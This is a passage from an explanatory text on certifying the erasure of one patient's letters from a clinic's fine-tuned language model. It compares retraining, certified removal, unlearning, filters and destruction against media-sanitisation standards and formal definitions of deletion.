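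Each download is a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. Cryptographic erase does not work on these copies because the developer published the weights unencrypted, so there is no key to destroy. A licence could require users to delete old versions, but the developer would have to find the users to enforce it. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest building in an update mechanism like those in ordinary software, though they expect problems with bandwidth and enforcement. Users can also keep the old weights by disconnecting the computer from the network.

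### The clinic's partner

Suppose the clinic had given its model's weights to a hospital before the patient's request. The hospital fine-tuned them on 20,000 letters of its own and installed a compressed version on its wards. It also gave a full-size copy to a software supplier, which merged it with another model and published the result. The clinic knows about the hospital but not about the supplier.

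The clinic notifies the hospital and identifies the file by its fingerprint. A clinic employee should take the test to the hospital, run it there and remove the patient's letters afterwards. Sending the letters with the notice would create new copies of them. Suppose the hospital's version outputs the passage from letter 1 in one answer in 4,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the clinic's old model. Further training has made the passage less likely to appear, but a script collecting one answer per second would still have a 63% chance of finding it in about 67 minutes.

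Replacing the file that the clinic originally sent would not fix the hospital's own version. The hospital has to start from the clinic's retrained weights and repeat its fine-tuning. If its letters are about as long as the clinic's and it makes the same ten passes, this costs about

20,000 ÷ 50,000 × $50 = $20.

It then erases the old weights it received, its own old version, the checkpoints, the copies on the wards and any backups. It confirms the erasure to the clinic in writing and also tells the supplier. The clinic learns the supplier's name only at this point.

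The supplier can merge the hospital's new version with the other model, replace the published file and post a notice. Suppose 300 people have downloaded the old file and the website recorded no names. The clinic cannot get those copies back, but it can download the old file before the supplier removes it and test it for the four letters. If the passage from letter 1 appears in one answer in 50 million, ordinary users will almost certainly never see it. Someone who already suspects what is wrong with the patient could still use a copy to rank the possible diagnoses, so the clinic should tell the patient that these copies exist and what the test found.

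## Writing an erasure certificate for a model

The clinic has purged its old drive, retrained its model and erased every copy of the old weights it could reach. Its media certificates record what happened to each device but have no field for what a model learned. Tiwary and colleagues argue that a provider owes evidence of deletion to the person who requested the deletion. The clinic therefore wants to give the patient a certificate for the new model too, and the media standard is the obvious place to start.

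### The media standard applied to a model

The table lists eight requirements for sanitising a medium, taken mainly from the NIST guideline, and compares five ways of answering an erasure request. Certified removal here means changing the weights with a proven limit on how far the resulting model can differ from a retrained one.

| Requirement | Retraining | Certified removal | Approximate unlearning | Output filter | Destroying the model |
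|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target identified | Yes: four letters | Yes: four letters | Yes: four letters | Partly: names and phrases, not records | Yes: the whole model |
| Location known | Yes: the clinic removes the letters from the training file | Not needed: the proof covers all the weights | No | No | Yes for the clinic's files, no for unknown copies |
| Assumed attacker | Anyone who has only the new model | The same, up to the limit ε | Only attackers like those in the tests | Someone who types ordinary questions | A laboratory that gets the old drive |
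| Technique with a known mechanism | Yes: the letters never enter the calculation | Yes, if the proof's assumptions hold | No: the letters become less likely in answers but may stay in the weights | No: it blocks answers and erases nothing | Yes: the storage methods |
| Verification (the operation completed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: the filter is running | Yes, for each known file |
| Validation (the data is effectively gone) | Yes, after an audit and recovery tests | Yes, if someone checks the assumptions | No: tests can reveal failure but cannot establish success | No | Yes, for known copies |
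| Partial or whole | Whole model replaced, other letters' influence kept | Partial | Partial | Neither | Whole |
| Record kept | Training file, program, random seed, fingerprint of the published weights | Log of the run, ε, δ and number of removals so far | Settings, tests and results | Blocking rules, which may contain personal data | A certificate for each medium and a list of recipients |

All five methods can meet the requirements for verification and records, so a certificate that covered only those would look as good for a filter as for retraining. The clinic therefore also has to state the mechanism and the grounds for validation.

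The July 2025 NIST draft assumes that an organisation can correctly identify where its information is, and warns that an organisation that can't will probably lose control of some media. Nobody can identify where one patient's data is in a set of weights. Retraining avoids this problem because the clinic removes the letters from a searchable file and then trains new weights on the rest.

Certified removal does well in the table, but the clinic could hardly use it. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all methods with proofs of removal were developed for models that classify or predict, and do not transfer directly to models that generate text.

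### Why clear, purge and destroy do not carry over

The certificate would mislead the patient if it borrowed the storage standards' terms and called a filter "clearing", unlearning "purging" and deleting the model "destroying" it.

Clearing and filtering are both meant to stop someone who uses the normal interface from retrieving the data. Clearing normally overwrites every address the user can reach, and according to the NIST draft, overwriting typically hinders recovery even in a laboratory. But a filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it gives no protection against anyone who gets around it.

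One kind of clearing, a factory reset that deletes only the pointers to the files, does resemble a filter. The draft accepts this only where the device does not support rewriting and its user interface does not help anyone retrieve the data. A filtered model meets neither condition, because the clinic can replace the weights and a user who rewords a question may still get the answer through the filtered interface.

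Purging has to withstand a laboratory. A block erase does this by removing the electric charge that stored the data, and a cryptographic erase by leaving the attacker with 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The case for approximate unlearning is a list of attacks that happened to fail. Suppose 20 attacks on a model have failed. If the next attack came at random from the same pool, the clinic could be 95% confident only that its chance of success was below

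1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

A real attacker would choose a method that suits the model, so even 14% may be too optimistic.

The evidence for AES, the cipher in most self-encrypting drives, is much better than the evidence for unlearning. Nobody has proved that AES is unbreakable, so confidence in it also rests on failed attacks. But cryptographers have attacked the same published cipher for over two decades, and their results apply to every drive that uses it correctly. Each run of unlearning produces different weights, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about the next. Researchers have also repeatedly defeated published unlearning methods, sometimes just by compressing the weights.

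Unlike a drive, a model can exist in several places at once, so melting one drive does nothing to a copy on another. The clinic can honestly call a model "destroyed" only if it has purged or destroyed every medium that held a copy, or erased every copy of the key. It cannot say this of its old model, because about 300 people have downloaded a file that the software supplier made partly from that model.

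### Three definitions of deletion

A standard for models would need a definition of successful erasure that does not depend on how disks work. Computer scientists have proposed several, and three are useful here.

Reardon and colleagues call data securely deleted if an adversary "given some manner of access to the system" cannot recover it. They also rank adversaries by their capabilities, including computing power. A method that defeats one adversary also defeats any other who is no stronger in any respect, which can shorten a certificate. If someone who has the new model's weights cannot recover the patient's data, the clinic does not need a separate claim about a receptionist who knows the same things about the patient.

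Under this definition, retraining works against an attacker who sees only the new model, but it can fail against one who also has a copy of the old weights. A filter can also meet the definition, but only against an attacker limited to the kinds of question it blocks.

The definition is hard to apply to models because a model retrained without the patient's letters may still predict her illness from her medicines. An answer counts as recovery only if it is better than one the attacker could have got from a model trained without her data.

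Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, build this comparison into their definition. They imagine two worlds. In the real one, a person gives data to an organisation and later has it deleted. In the ideal one, she never contacts the organisation at all. Let D be any procedure that examines the organisation's memory, together with everything the rest of the world has seen, and answers 1 or 0. Deletion succeeds if, for every D,

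|Pr[D(real world) = 1] − Pr[D(ideal world) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount.

This means nobody can tell from what is left that her data was ever there. Small traces count as well as the data itself. For example, if a server stores files side by side, a gap may reveal the size of a deleted file.

Retraining makes the clinic's weights meet this requirement, but the clinic as a whole still fails it because, before the request, it gave a hospital weights shaped partly by the patient's letters. It cannot undo what the hospital saw. Garg and colleagues accept that their definition forbids an organisation from revealing any personal data to outsiders, and they offer a weaker version for organisations that share data but pass on deletion requests. Destroying the old model does not undo the disclosure either. A filter fails the requirement because the influence of the letters remains in memory, and nobody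 can show that approximate unlearning meets it. Training with differential privacy can meet it without any later change to the model, as long as deletion requests do not cover too much data.

The definition also does not cover the letter about the patient's husband that mentions her illness. Garg and colleagues assume that the person passes nothing to the other parties, so that the organisation cannot receive the same information from them.

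Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, find this approach too strict for many services. No public bulletin board could satisfy it, since people post there to be read. Under their alternative, deletion-as-control, an organisation may use a person's data freely until she asks for its deletion. Afterwards, the organisation's memory may depend on her data only through the effects it has already had on other people.

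To test this, they look for a plausible history without her:

1. Run the real system, and record its random choices R, the messages it received from everyone else, and its final state after the deletion.
2. Find other random choices R′ that are about as likely as R, within limits ε and δ like those of differential privacy.
3. Run the system again with R′ and only the other people's messages. It must end in the same state with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

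The fitted line is a simple case because fitting it involves no random choices. Deleting the point (5, 10) and refitting gives y = 2.0 + 0.7x, which is exactly the line the other four points produce, so a history without the deleted point exists. The old line, y = 0.2 + 1.6x, has no such history because those four points never produce it.

Retraining the model or destroying the clinic's copies of the old one meets this definition if the clinic's files and databases also keep no trace of the deleted letters. A filter doesn't meet it, because the weights are part of the system's state. Approximate unlearning might meet it in a particular case, but nobody would know without a proof. With differentially private training, the organisation can delete the data set after training and ignore every later request. The strength of the guarantee depends on ε and δ, and it may be weak for a patient with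 four letters.

Deletion-as-control suits the clinic's certificate best because it concerns what the clinic still holds. However, it allows copies held by others to remain. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, Bob reposts what Alice wrote, and his post can stay after she deletes hers. The clinic could likewise meet the definition while the hospital keeps its old weights, although the patient would surely want to know about them. The clinic should therefore list copies held elsewhere and describe the attacker the way Reardon and colleagues do.

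### Standards work on unlearning

As of December 2026, neither ISO/IEC nor IEEE appears to have published or drafted a standard for machine unlearning. Their closest documents cover related problems.

ISO/IEC 27091, a standard on privacy in AI, will help organisations identify privacy risks throughout an AI system's life, evaluate their consequences and treat them, according to ISO's *Cybersecurity and Privacy*. The website of Serbia's standards body lists it as a final draft, with a date of 13 July 2026. ISO/IEC 27555 gives guidelines for deleting personal data in organisations. According to ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a draft second edition covers shared terms, rules for deletion and documentation. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 27555* is a draft European version of these guidelines.

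Two other projects cover steps a developer takes before anyone asks for erasure. ISO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes early work on de-identifying data for machine learning, and IEEE approved a project on differential privacy in 2023.

A proposal on the website of BIS, the Indian standards body, mentions machine unlearning. It would lead to a technical specification that builds on ISO/IEC 27091. The proposal identifies the main obstacle as "our incomplete knowledge on presence of specific data within the model".

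The NIST guideline covers paper and storage media. The EDPB's opinion requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant but does not specify a test procedure. For now, an organisation that wants to certify a model has to choose its own tests and pass marks.

### A proposed pass mark

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, propose pass marks for fine-tuned models like the clinic's. Before judging any unlearning method, they check the membership test itself. They repeat the fine-tuning without the deleted records and use the test to compare those records with others that were also left out. The retrained model cannot have learned the deleted records from fine-tuning, so the test should do no better than guessing. If its score (AUC) is outside 0.45 to 0.55, they reject the test.

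On one collection of book passages, the retrained model scored 0.257, so the test would have rejected a model that had been fine-tuned without the deleted records. According to the collection's labels, the published model had probably seen the deleted passages, but not the comparison passages, in its original training. When Gulati and Wunder used comparison passages from the same source as the deleted ones, the score rose to 0.523.

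An unlearned model then has to pass several checks at once. Its own membership score must be between 0.45 and 0.55. Its error on the deleted records must also move towards that of the retrained model, which they measure as

(error after unlearning − error before) ÷ (error after retraining − error before).

This fraction must be at least 0.5 for the deleted records. For the retained records, the change in error divided by the same denominator must be within 0.2 of zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, may rise by at most 10% on retained and unseen records.

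Suppose the error on the deleted records is 2.00 before unlearning, 2.30 after it and 2.40 after retraining. Unlearning produces 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 of the increase that retraining produces, which passes. If the error on the retained records rises from 2.00 to 2.09, perplexity is multiplied by e^0.09, an increase of about 9%, which also passes. But this 0.09 rise is about 0.23 of the 0.40 rise that retraining produces on the deleted records, so the method fails because it disturbs the retained records too much.

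Gulati and Wunder tried three unlearning methods, including gradient difference and NPO with a retain term. They had both a valid test and unlearned models to judge for only one collection and model, and no version of the three methods passed there. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Gulati and Wunder describe their limits as engineering tolerances, not a formal guarantee.

The membership limit is also unsuitable for a single patient. Each of their runs compared 200 deleted records with 300 others, and at that sample size random guessing scores between 0.45 and 0.55 about 94% of the time. With one patient's four letters and 199 controls, it does so only about 27% of the time, so even a perfectly retrained model would usually fail.

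A developer could still use the audit to approve a method before applying it to individual requests. The audit would test the method on hundreds of records and require retraining the model a few times. The developer would then certify to the patient that the method had passed, much as a drive's owner relies on a laboratory's test of the same model of drive. This certificate would be weaker evidence than a test on her own letters.

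### Two versions of the clinic's certificate

The table shows a draft certificate for each of the clinic's two candidate models. The clinic put the retrained model into service. The column for the gradient-difference model shows what the clinic could have certified if it had been unable to retrain and had kept that model instead. The details are invented, and the probabilities come from the recovery tests, in which the highest control scored about one in a billion.

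| Field | Retrained model | Gradient-difference model |
|---|---|---|
| Request and target | Request 17, letters 1 to 4 | Request 17, letters 1 to 4 |
| Model | Name, version and fingerprint of the weights | The same details |
| Method | Fine-tuning of the published weights on the other 49,996 letters | Gradient difference applied to the old weights |
| Claim | The clinic made this model without the four letters | Ordinary questions did not bring out the four letters in the tests below. The weights may still hold them |
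| Against whom | Anyone who has the new model, including its weights, but no copy or descendant of the old one | Staff who question the uncompressed model on the clinic's server. No claim against anyone with the weights |
| Check of the procedure | An independent auditor searched the training file, repeated the run and got identical weights | An independent auditor confirmed the program and settings |
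| Letter 1, model as it is | 1 in 20 billion: pass | 1 in 100 billion: pass |
| Letter 1, after 4-bit compression | 1 in 10 billion: pass | 1 in 20,000: fail |
| Letter 1, after training on letters 3 and 4 | 1 in 5 billion: pass | 1 in 50 million: fail |
| Outside the claim | Mentions of the patient in other people's letters, anything the published model already held, and guesses from her medicines | The same, and any attack that the clinic did not try |
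| Copies of the old model | Clinic's copies purged, with media certificates attached. Hospital's erasure confirmed in writing. About 300 downloads of the supplier's old file cannot be recalled | The same. The clinic must not give the new weights to anyone |
| Valid until | No end date for the claim about training. Tests repeated after any change to the model, and within three years | Six months, or earlier if the clinic changes the model or someone publishes an attack that works on this method |
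| Decision | Approved | Approved only for temporary use, with a date for retraining |
| Signatures | Technician, auditor and data protection officer | The same people |

For the retrained model, the clinic makes a claim about how it produced the weights, which an auditor can check. The clinic should avoid the term "exact unlearning", which Bogen and colleagues also avoid because readers may take it to mean that a method can perfectly unlearn anything. "Made without your four letters" is easier to understand and doesn't imply anything about what the model might infer.

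For the gradient-difference model, the clinic can describe only its test results, and it has to include the failures. A certificate that gave only the score of 1 in 100 billion would make this model look better than the retrained one. It would also fail to meet the EDPB's test, which covers extracting data from the weights as well as by questioning the model.

Media certificates have no expiry date, but a model's certificate needs one because people compress, retrain and merge models. The three-year limit follows the NIST draft, under which organisations review the sensitivity of a system's information at least that often. The six-month limit for gradient difference is a judgement. A longer period would be hard to defend, since researchers showed that compression could undo NPO in the same year that others proposed the method.

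The certificate identifies the patient by a request number because including her name would leave a trace of her, and both Garg's and Cohen's definitions cover such traces. The clinic still needs a record to show a regulator, so it can store the list linking request numbers to names separately, encrypt it with a dedicated key, and erase that key when it no longer needs the record.

Garg and colleagues consider it impossible in general for an organisation to prove that it deleted data, because a dishonest one can always keep a secret copy, so they do not try to require such proof. The signatures therefore matter as much as the tests, since they identify who is responsible if the certificate is false.

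In the NIST draft, validation ends with the organisation accepting whatever risk remains. That is reasonable when a company erases its own trade secrets. Here the clinic would be accepting a risk that falls on the patient, so she should receive the whole certificate, including the failed tests and the copies that nobody can recall.
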